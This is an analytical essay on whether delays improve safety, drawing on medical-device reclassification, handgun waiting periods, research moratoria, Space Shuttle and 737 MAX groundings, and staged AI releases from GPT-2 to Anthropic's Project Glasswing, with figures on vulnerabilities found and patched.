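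Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, raised a problem with the injury data in an earlier version of the study. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves to Class I happened during the same years. This overlap could distort the comparison between devices. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reclassified device injures 10 people a year and its comparison device injures 20. If the database captures a tenth of all injuries before the reclassification and all of them afterwards, the recorded gap between the devices grows from one injury a year to 10. The reclassified device then appears to have avoided nine injuries a year, even though neither device's real injury rate has changed.

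Rogers matched devices on their earlier reports, but small counts from an incomplete database are a poor guide to the true numbers. The 2015 check does little to answer this objection, because the database's coverage had been stable for years by then and no change would be expected under Fiedler's explanation either. The difference between large and small firms is better evidence for the liability explanation, and so are the patents, which don't come from the injury database. After a device moved to Class I, the probability that its patents in a given year included one that stressed safety roughly doubled.

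The age of the technology also seems to matter. When the FDA relaxed the rules, severe injuries became a larger share of all reports for young types of device and a smaller share for old ones. The dividing line was about 30 years on the market for moves from Class III to Class II and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. Rogers notes that over 80% of Class III devices are already past 30 years and suggests that many could move to Class II. Fiedler doubts that the results apply to these devices, because the FDA picked the reclassified ones for being unusually safe for their class. The general pattern is easier to believe than the exact ages. When people have used a product for decades, doctors know most of the ways it fails and will seldom learn anything from a ten-month wait for another version.

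### Waiting alone

In many American states, handgun buyers must wait a few days before taking the gun home. Nobody tests or improves the gun in the meantime. Some laws also require a background check, but the waiting period applies even to buyers who pass it. These laws are therefore about as close as policy comes to imposing a delay and nothing else.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change in such laws from 1970 to 2014. Their equation for a given state and year is

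ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × waiting period + γ × background check + other factors.

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as attitudes to guns, and the year effect accounts for national changes over time. β therefore compares the change in deaths in states that introduced or dropped a waiting period with the change in states that did not. For gun homicides β is −0.186, which corresponds to 17% fewer deaths with a waiting period, since *e*^(−0.186) is 0.83. The standard error of 0.071 gives a plausible range of roughly 5% to 28% fewer.

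Luca and colleagues also used a natural experiment. In February 1994 the Brady Act, a federal law, imposed background checks and a five-day wait on handgun sales by licensed dealers. An instant computer check replaced the wait in November 1998. Some states already had similar rules, so the law changed practice only in the others. *Homicide and Suicide Rates* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) compared the two groups and found a clear fall only in gun suicides among people aged 55 and over. Luca and colleagues checked each state's rules and reclassified 16 states, many of which already had a wait or had adopted instant checks. The Act had required only 19 states to introduce a new waiting period. With this classification, they again found a 17% fall in gun homicides.

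Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, studied many of the same laws and found fewer gun suicides but no significant effect on homicide. The table's percentages for Luca and colleagues come from their regressions with the full set of controls.

| Analysis | Gun homicides | Gun suicides | Suicides by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, 1977–2014 | −17% | −7% | no clear change |
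| The same, allowing for each state's own trend | −12% | no clear change | +5%, borderline |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act years | −17% | −6% | no clear change |
| Edwards and colleagues, 1990–2013 | no significant effect | −2% to −5% | no significant increase |

The second row weakens the claim that waiting periods prevent suicide. When Luca and colleagues let each state follow its own long-term trend, the fall in gun suicides disappeared and suicides by other means rose. Edwards and colleagues also allowed for state trends but still found a reduction, and newer work tends to support their finding. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, who found 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall. The fall in overall suicides is the better measure because it doesn't count people who switched to another method.

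Arnold and Priestley found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Buyers closer to such a state may have a substitute within an hour's drive. The study therefore offers measured evidence of a problem that researchers modeling the withholding of AI systems could only assume, which is that people can turn to substitutes. However, distance is a fairly weak barrier compared with the difficulty of stealing a frontier model.

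### Why the homicide results are harder to believe

A 17% fall in gun homicides would be remarkable. In a conference version of their paper, Edwards and colleagues cite evidence that about 80% of criminal offenders get their guns from private or illegal sources, where no dealer makes them wait. If the same were true of killers, a waiting period could directly affect only about a fifth of gun homicides, and it would have to prevent about 85% of those to reduce the total by 17%. It could also work indirectly, by reducing the number of guns that owners later sell or have stolen, but that should take years.

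The timing also raises some doubt. In the estimates by Luca and colleagues, gun homicides were already about 7% lower in the year before a state adopted its law. That is well within the range of chance, but violence could already have been falling in those states. Edwards and colleagues found that past homicide rates often helped predict which states would adopt a delay, while past suicide rates hardly ever did. They looked separately at killings by partners, where sudden anger is a common motive, and found no effect there either.

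Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, used a different event, a nationwide six-month surge in demand for guns that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states where buyers couldn't get a gun immediately, and homicide rates there were 3% lower than in the other states. Because every state faced the same surge, this comparison doesn't depend on when politicians passed their laws. Waiting periods may well prevent some homicides, but an effect of a few per cent is more consistent with how killers get their guns than one of 17%.

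### When a few days are enough

Many suicidal crises are short. Edwards and colleagues cite a study in which 70% of people who survived a nearly fatal attempt had considered suicide for less than an hour beforehand. Most people who survive an attempt later die of something else, so getting through the crisis usually prevents a suicide rather than delaying it. Guns also make attempts much more likely to be fatal.

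The length of the intention matters so much because, if intentions end at random and last *d* days on average, the share that outlast a wait of *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/*d*).

| Average length of the intention | Still there after 2 days | After 5 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | under 1% | practically none |
| 1 month | 94% | 85% | 63% |
| 1 year | 99% | 99% | 96% |

The lengths are invented, but the pattern fits Edwards and colleagues' finding that waits of a week or more had no additional effect on suicide. The shortest wait in their data was 48 hours. If the danger passes within a day, a two-day wait averts most of it, and a longer one mainly inconveniences people who want a gun for sport or protection.

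Most people who die by suicide with a gun did not buy it that week, which limits how many deaths a waiting period could prevent. Studies of individual deaths suggest that about 5% of the guns were bought less than two weeks before the death in one study, and at least 8% less than a week before in another. A waiting period could therefore reduce gun suicides by about 2–5% at most by interrupting a crisis. Luca and colleagues report a range that reaches 11%, and a fall that large would need some other cause, such as fewer people owning guns.

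The risk of suicide also remains high long after a handgun purchase. Wintemute, Wright and colleagues (1999) followed 238,292 people who bought handguns in California, which already had a waiting period, and found that suicide was their leading cause of death in the first year. Cummings and Koepsell, in *The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, found about twice the normal risk of suicide for more than five years. Some of the added risk exists because people already at risk are more likely to buy guns, but a delay of a few days can't do much for someone whose crisis comes three years later.

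### What separates the cases

Kelsey's delay of thalidomide worked because evidence about the drug was arriving from abroad every month. When a drug reviewer has only a file of completed trials, extra weeks help if the file can answer a question the reviewer still has, but do very little if only years of use would answer it. Extra time helps least with mature medical devices, because hardly any questions about them remain. In a suicidal crisis, waiting can help even without new evidence, because the danger itself fades. But a criminal gang that spends months planning an attack will still want an AI model after a five-day wait.

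Evidence also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Kelsey could keep the drug off the market for as long as she had doubts, and the 1962 law strengthened that power. An official with a deadline can still refuse but faces consequences for doing so, and the bunching of approvals suggests that these consequences affect decisions. Under a waiting period, the dealer has no reason to refuse, and buyers stop the sale themselves if they change their minds. Where Rogers found that a regulator could safely reduce its oversight, a court, which also had power over the company, appears to have stepped in.

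Americans lost very little by going without another sedative for 14 months. But if a drug that prevents heart attacks were delayed that long, thousands of people could die, and a safer label at the end would not make up for their deaths. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and can sue, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it exists. This gives an agency a reason to wait too long, and an agency that licensed AI models as the FDA licenses drugs would have the same reason. Unlike most people who argue about delay, Philipson and colleagues tried to count both groups of patients.

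## Histories of research moratoria and safety groundings

Economists who study drug review can compare hundreds of products, but they seldom see what anyone did during the extra months of review. Historians and official inquiries have recorded which problems people worked on during a few well-known pauses in biology, spaceflight and aviation, and which problems recurred afterward.

| What stopped | When | Length | Who could end the stop |
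|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 – February 1975 | 7 months | scientists, at a conference |
| US funding for some virus experiments | October 2014 – December 2017 | 38 months | the US government |
| Space Shuttle flights after *Challenger* | January 1986 – September 1988 | 32 months | the space agency NASA |
| Space Shuttle flights after *Columbia* | February 2003 – July 2005 | 30 months | NASA |
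| US flights of the Boeing 737 MAX | March 2019 – November 2020 | 20 months | the aviation regulator |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one species into the DNA of another. One early experiment, which put frog genes into bacteria, worried scientists and attracted entrepreneurs, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). The scientists feared that genes for cancer or drug resistance might cross into new species and escape from the laboratory.

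In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published an open letter about recombinant DNA research. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the committee requested a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an international conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. The halt mainly covered experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from tumour viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Complying was probably easier for them than it would be for AI companies, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories depended on public grants, and Genentech, the first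 company founded to exploit the technique, was not founded until 1976.

The organisers spent the seven months preparing the conference, and panels of scientists sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with lawyers and journalists present. *The Scientist* later called the meeting "contentious and grueling". The participants had hardly any measurements of the danger, so they agreed on precautions. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should be stronger where the estimated risk was higher. Containment could be physical, such as sealed rooms and filtered cabinets, or biological, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most of the halted work could resume on these terms,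 but a few kinds of experiment stayed off limits.

In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and made compliance a condition of its grants. It began to relax the guidelines within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions.

The guidelines probably did more to protect the public than the halt did, if either did. They governed many experiments for years, while the halt covered a few kinds for seven months and produced almost no new data on the danger. But the halt may have made the guidelines easier to agree on, because no laboratory was partway through a disputed experiment that strict rules would have ruined. The NIH could also have put conditions on its grants without a halt, so it is hard to say how much the halt contributed.

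Ordinary recombinant DNA experiments were also probably never very dangerous. Nobody has traced an outbreak to one, which could mean that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. After the rules were relaxed, laboratories did far more experiments with far lighter precautions, and still no outbreak followed, which suggests that the stricter precautions had been unnecessary. In the late 1970s, NIH researchers also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were much less likely to become infected than mice that received the virus itself. This evidence doesn't cover the few experiments that stayed under tight control, such as those involving genes for deadly toxins.

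### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new property or strengthen one it already has. In 2011 it emerged that two research groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists disagreed about whether such work helps the world prepare for a pandemic or risks starting one.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) attributes the decision to a recent series of accidents in government laboratories. But the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) points out that those accidents had no connection with the bird flu studies. The pause applied to research that had not caused the accidents but could cause much more serious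 ones.

The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, said officials would use the time to assess the research and write a policy for future funding. This took more than three years, until December 2017, when the department adopted a review framework and the NIH lifted the pause (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

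The framework requires an extra review of a proposal if the researchers can reasonably expect to create or use an enhanced pathogen that is likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The reviewers ask, among other things, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. They can accept the proposal, refuse it or ask for changes, and the funding agency makes the final decision.

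ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists only four projects. Two were flu projects that had done other research during the pause. The reviewers accepted both with changes meant to reduce the risks, and the NIH released the money in 2019, over four years after the pause began. The reviewers refused the most dangerous part of a third project, referred in 2019, and the NIH funded only the rest. The fourth, referred in 2024, received no funding. The Congressional Research Service counted the third project as approved with extra precautions, but ASPR's account is later and more detailed.

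The two refusals show that the framework could change a decision. It is harder to say how often it did, because the reviewers saw only what the funding agency sent them. Of the 11 projects without an exemption, two reached the reviewers. The other nine may have ended, dropped the disputed experiments or fallen outside the framework's definition. The Congressional Research Service also found no public data on proposals that scientists withdrew once they faced a review. If scientists withdrew many, the framework had a much larger effect than its four cases suggest.

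It is also impossible to tell whether the pause prevented an accident. If each of the 11 projects had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of releasing a dangerous virus (an invented figure), the total chance over the 38 months would be about 3.4%, so there would almost certainly have been no accident even without the pause.

The dispute resumed after COVID-19 because the NIH had funded a study of bat coronaviruses involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH said that neither the pause nor the framework had applied to that study. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, to take effect a year later. The day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement. The first pause had produced a decision-making procedure, but scientists and politicians still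 disagreed about which experiments were worth the risk.

### The Space Shuttle after *Challenger*

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal, or O-ring, in a joint of one booster rocket. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and the night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers then overruled the engineers.

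NASA took 32 months to redesign and test the booster joint that failed on Challenger, and the joint never caused another accident. A presidential commission had asked for tests across the full range of temperatures and as close as possible to launch conditions. NASA also redesigned other high-risk parts, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*.

The commission also wanted a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at each space centre still reported to that centre's director.

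In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Two weeks later, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through the hole, and another seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that management had "undone over time" the reforms made after *Challenger*, and that the practices behind that accident had returned. Managers again worried too little about parts that did not perform as designed, safety staff kept quiet, and everyone felt pressure to meet the launch schedule.

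Safety oversight of the space shuttle weakened gradually. The shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in about a decade, and NASA cut safety staff and gave more of the work to contractors. Most of the remaining safety staff depended on the programme for their funding, so they had to criticise the people who paid them. Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, managers expected worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of asking for proof that it was safe.

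Managers also treated the foam much as their predecessors had treated the seals. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but it shed foam on most flights, and each safe landing made the problem seem more normal. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for an explanation by December, then postponed the deadline until after the next two flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s.

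The foam was a technical fault that NASA had known about in 1986. During the *Challenger* inquiry, the shuttle programme's manager even cited the handling of foam damage as an example of how well NASA managed risk. The long grounding also left this danger in place, because foam had not caused the accident under investigation.

### The Space Shuttle after *Columbia*

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 15 recommendations for NASA to carry out before it flew the shuttle again. An independent panel, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), found that NASA had met 12 of them, including those on management. NASA had not managed to stop the fuel tank from shedding debris, make the shuttle tough enough to withstand it, or develop a reliable way to repair damage in orbit. The panel warned that the tank would always shed debris, possibly in pieces large enough to do serious damage. But the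 panel had no power to stop a launch, and NASA's head decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Foam from one part of the fuel tank had doomed *Columbia*, so NASA removed the foam there before *Discovery* flew in July 2005. On that flight, a large piece came off another part of the tank, according to BTW Media. Engineers had expected no piece much larger than a marshmallow, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. NASA stopped flights again for a redesign, and the next shuttle flew in July 2006. The tanks still shed foam after that, but NASA lost no more shuttles before it retired them in 2011.

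Seven of the panel's 26 members disagreed with the favourable verdict on management. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go* reports their view that NASA still put its schedule ahead of safety and was unwilling to learn from its mistakes. They argued in a separate statement that judging the recommendations one at a time gave a misleading impression of progress (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*). The aftermath of *Challenger* gives some support to their caution, because inspectors who confirm that a safety office exists on the day flights resume can't check whether it will still have enough staff 15 years later.

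### Did the stops make the Shuttle safer?

Even so, the shuttle probably did become much safer. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's risk model and 30 years of experience to estimate how dangerous the shuttle was at different dates. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

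A news report reproduced on collectSPACE gives NASA's estimates of the risk of disaster on early shuttle flights as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 10, NASA would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the next 87 flights safely, as it did. The early estimates may be too high, though, because they imply an expected loss of two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights, and NASA lost one.

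The shuttle's accident record alone is weak evidence that the grounding after *Challenger* made flights safer. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights and one in the next 88. Even if every flight had been equally dangerous, the chance of at least one of the two losses coming in the first 25 would have been 40%. The evidence for improved safety therefore comes mainly from engineers' knowledge of what they repaired.

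### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new system called MCAS, which could push the nose down to prevent a stall. DW's *Boeing 737 Max cleared to fly again by FAA* explains that the system relied on a single sensor and that pilots struggled to correct it when it went wrong.

In December 2018, between the two crashes, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the system. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, and the second crash came before the software was ready. Other countries then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, calls the 20-month grounding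 the longest of a jetliner in US history.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, respond only once to a given problem, and let pilots overpower it. The FAA asked experts from NASA, the US Air Force and elsewhere, none of whom had worked on the original approval, to review the changes. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the agency addressed all of their recommendations for the return to service before it lifted the grounding. A separate panel examined how the FAA had originally approved the flight controls. Boeing also had to convince regulators abroad, who made their own decisions.

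The aircraft returned to service gradually. Flying reports that airlines first had to install the new software and meet new maintenance and training requirements. According to IndustryWeek, the FAA also had to approve each US airline's training programme and individually certify every aircraft built since the grounding began.

Boeing (2020) said that the lessons of the crashes had "reshaped our company" and sharpened its focus on safety and quality. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts that should have held the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it to repair rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back or recorded their removal.

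| Subject | What the 2019–20 grounding required |
|---|---|
| Flight-control software | a redesign, which outside experts and foreign regulators reviewed |
| Pilot training | new training, with FAA approval for each US airline |
| Aircraft in storage | maintenance before they flew again |
| Newly built aircraft | an individual FAA certificate for each one |
| How the factory records and checks its work | no reform before flights could resume |

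The FAA still required an individual certificate for each aircraft when Boeing built the Alaska Airlines plane in 2023. But the bolts were missing from behind a cabin wall, where nobody inspecting the finished aircraft would have noticed. Finding the mistake would have required a check during assembly or a reliable record of the repair. After the accident, the FAA audited the factory and limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. Unlike a grounding of finished aircraft, the production limit gave Boeing a direct financial reason to improve its factory.

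### What long stops repaired

The booster joint and the flight-control software had specific faults, and engineers could redesign and test both parts. Neither vehicle flew again until the new version had passed its tests, and neither fault caused another accident in the years that followed. NASA also tried to stop the foam loss, but it could resume flights without having succeeded, and foam came off again on the next flight. The groundings did less to fix weaknesses in the organisations, because a safety office, unlike a redesigned joint, needs money and influence every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

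Each case can also support a different conclusion. The recombinant DNA halt was short and fixed no known fault, but its main legacy was organisational. It led to NIH guidelines, still in force in 2022, that give each institution's biosafety committee a role in overseeing the work. The gain-of-function pause also had an organisational effect, giving the health department a way, for several years, to refuse experiments that the NIH's scientific reviewers had approved.

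Hindsight may have made NASA look worse than it was. If the foam had missed *Columbia*'s wing, the same managers and budget might have been taken as evidence that the *Challenger* reforms had worked. The board tried to see past decisions as NASA's staff had seen them at the time, but it was still looking for the causes of a disaster it knew had happened. At Boeing, the missing bolts may have been an isolated factory mistake, which would make them weak evidence of whether the grounding changed the company.

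The four cases are too few to support a general rule, have no comparison group, and are not a random sample. They are famous partly because of what went wrong before or after the stop, so they probably don't include a stop that prevented a disaster without attracting notice. As with a small trial release, a period without accidents is only weak evidence that a repair worked.

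## Staged release of AI models from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

By November 2019, OpenAI had spent nine months publishing GPT-2 in stages and had found no strong evidence of misuse. In 2026 Anthropic held back a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that selected defenders could use it first. Unlike the GPT-2 release, this one produced counts of what the defenders repaired.

### GPT-2 in 2019

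OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released the model in stages. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it worked with four outside research groups and built software to detect text written by GPT-2.

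Some of this research affected the decision. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detection software caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI published the full model despite both findings. The Cornell study required time and private access to the full model, but it could have been done without releasing the smaller versions to the public first.

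By November, substitutes for the full model were also available. In August, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so anyone could download a model of that size for the last 11 weeks of the staged release. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model.

OpenAI's staff watched online forums for signs of GPT-2 being misused. In their report on the release, they said they had found some discussion of misuse but no direct cases, and they thought the people discussing it had little technical skill. They acknowledged that well-funded groups, such as government agencies, would be much harder to detect.

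This absence of misuse can't show that the stages worked, because a harmless model would have led to the same result. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose OpenAI had an 80% chance of finding no misuse if GPT-2 was dangerous and the stages contained the danger, and a 95% chance if GPT-2 was never much use to criminals. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would, after nine months with no misuse found, give the first a probability of 80/(80 + 95), or 46%, only slightly below the 50% they started with.

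The copy from Brown provides a slightly better test, because nobody released it in stages. No known wave of misuse followed, either in those 11 weeks or after OpenAI published the original. GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous, so a staged release had little harm to prevent. OpenAI couldn't have known that in February, and the delay helped it find out.

### Selected defenders get Mythos Preview

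Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious weaknesses in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not plan to release the model generally. Instead, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave it to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software.

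Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free credits for Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before relying on them for one like Mythos Preview.

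In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company didn't publish the list, but SecurityWeek, citing the Financial Times, reported that it included Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The expansion brought the number of organisations with access to about 200, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

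### From a suspected weakness to a repair

Finding a weakness protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published figures for most of these steps. Its update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the numbers for weaknesses of high or critical severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the dashboard's totals for all severities on that day. The last column gives the dashboard's figures for 2 November, as published by Anthropic (2026).

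| Step | High or critical, May | All severities, May | All severities, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags a possible weakness | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| People check it | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| They confirm that it is real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a partner firm reports it to the software's maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| The maintainers release a patch | 75 | 97 | 629 |
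| Users install the patch | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Reviewers checked the 1,752 serious candidates and confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical, so the model often overestimated severity. The later rows also include unchecked reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send them everything directly, and by November it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly. According to the dashboard, these may include false alarms.

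Anthropic said in May that a serious weakness took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such weaknesses they knew about. If the average covers only completed patches, it leaves out the slow ones, and the true average must be much longer.

Nobody has counted how many people have installed the patches, and Anthropic notes that releasing a patch does not guarantee that many have. Browsers usually update themselves, but a hospital may have to test a patch before installing it on equipment that patients depend on. Since attackers can learn from a patch, releasing one may briefly increase the danger for users who are slow to install it.

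### What the partners found in their own systems

The partners' results, which are separate from the open-source scan, look better. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 weaknesses that they or the model rated as high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 weaknesses in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

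By October, the partners' total for April to July was at least 129,000 verified weaknesses, compared with about 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scanning, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' data came from 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had come out.

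That is about one patch for every 14 weaknesses. But a single patch can repair several weaknesses, and a company that fixes its own online service may never release a patch, so the share repaired could be considerably higher. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the programme's impact to be at least five times the published figures. The 33 organisations were about a sixth of the partners, so Anthropic seems to be assuming that the others did almost as well, but the partners with the most results to report may have been the most likely to respond.

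Companies can repair their own code without waiting for others, and this seems to matter more than which model they use. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 weaknesses. Over a longer period, volunteers had patched 97 of the weaknesses found in the open-source scan. Anthropic also attributes the difference to companies being able to repair their own code. The customers' results also mean that some of the partners' repairs would have happened without privileged access to Mythos Preview.

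### Schneier's objection

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) accepted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the model was finding many weaknesses, some of them dangerous, but objected that almost none had been patched. He also found "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details and expecting people to trust it.

Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unpatched weaknesses, because attackers could have used them. Its policy was generally to publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch. In the meantime it published a hash of each finding, a fingerprint calculated from the text. When Anthropic reveals the finding, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text is the same. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the weakness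 is real or serious.

Anthropic also gave three explanations for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, some maintainers had probably patched weaknesses without announcing it, and the rest were overloaded. The first was reasonable in May but no longer applied by November. Even if all 629 patches were for weaknesses that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports. Some of the other 61% may have been duplicates or false alarms, but Schneier's complaint about patches has held up fairly well.

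Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the project most closely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed weaknesses in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, only 15 more than in September. The dashboard's count of 629 is probably higher because the ledger identifies a weakness only after its disclosure period ends. Repairs look slow by either count. From May to November, Anthropic's totals grew by roughly 150 reports and 23 patches a week.

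Many of the outstanding reports may not need a patch. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 25 he had judged by early November, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Outside firms had confirmed a much higher share, 94% of the findings they checked, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and curl's reports came through a service that doesn't check them first. One project can't show the overall error rate, but this case does show that maintainers have to check the reports themselves when Anthropic doesn't.

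### More help with repairs

In the first months, Anthropic found that it had too few people to check and repair all the weaknesses being discovered, so in June it said it would steadily move the programme's support from finding weaknesses to reporting and fixing them. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches. In August the company offered $35 million in credits to organisations that repair open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

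The credits pay for computing, which helps if a model can write the patch. They don't provide more maintainers, and a person still has to decide whether a patch breaks something else. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, the service curl used, which lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. By then, Poireault reports, Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The service gets findings to maintainers sooner, but it adds to the work that was already delaying repairs.

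### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people expected OpenAI to need about six months to catch up, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. The UK's AI Security Institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

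| AISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks, April | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Simulated attack on a company network, April | 3 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| The same attack, May | 6 of 10 runs (newer version) | 3 of 10 runs |
| Simulated attack on an industrial system | 3 of 10 runs (newer version, May) | none (April) |

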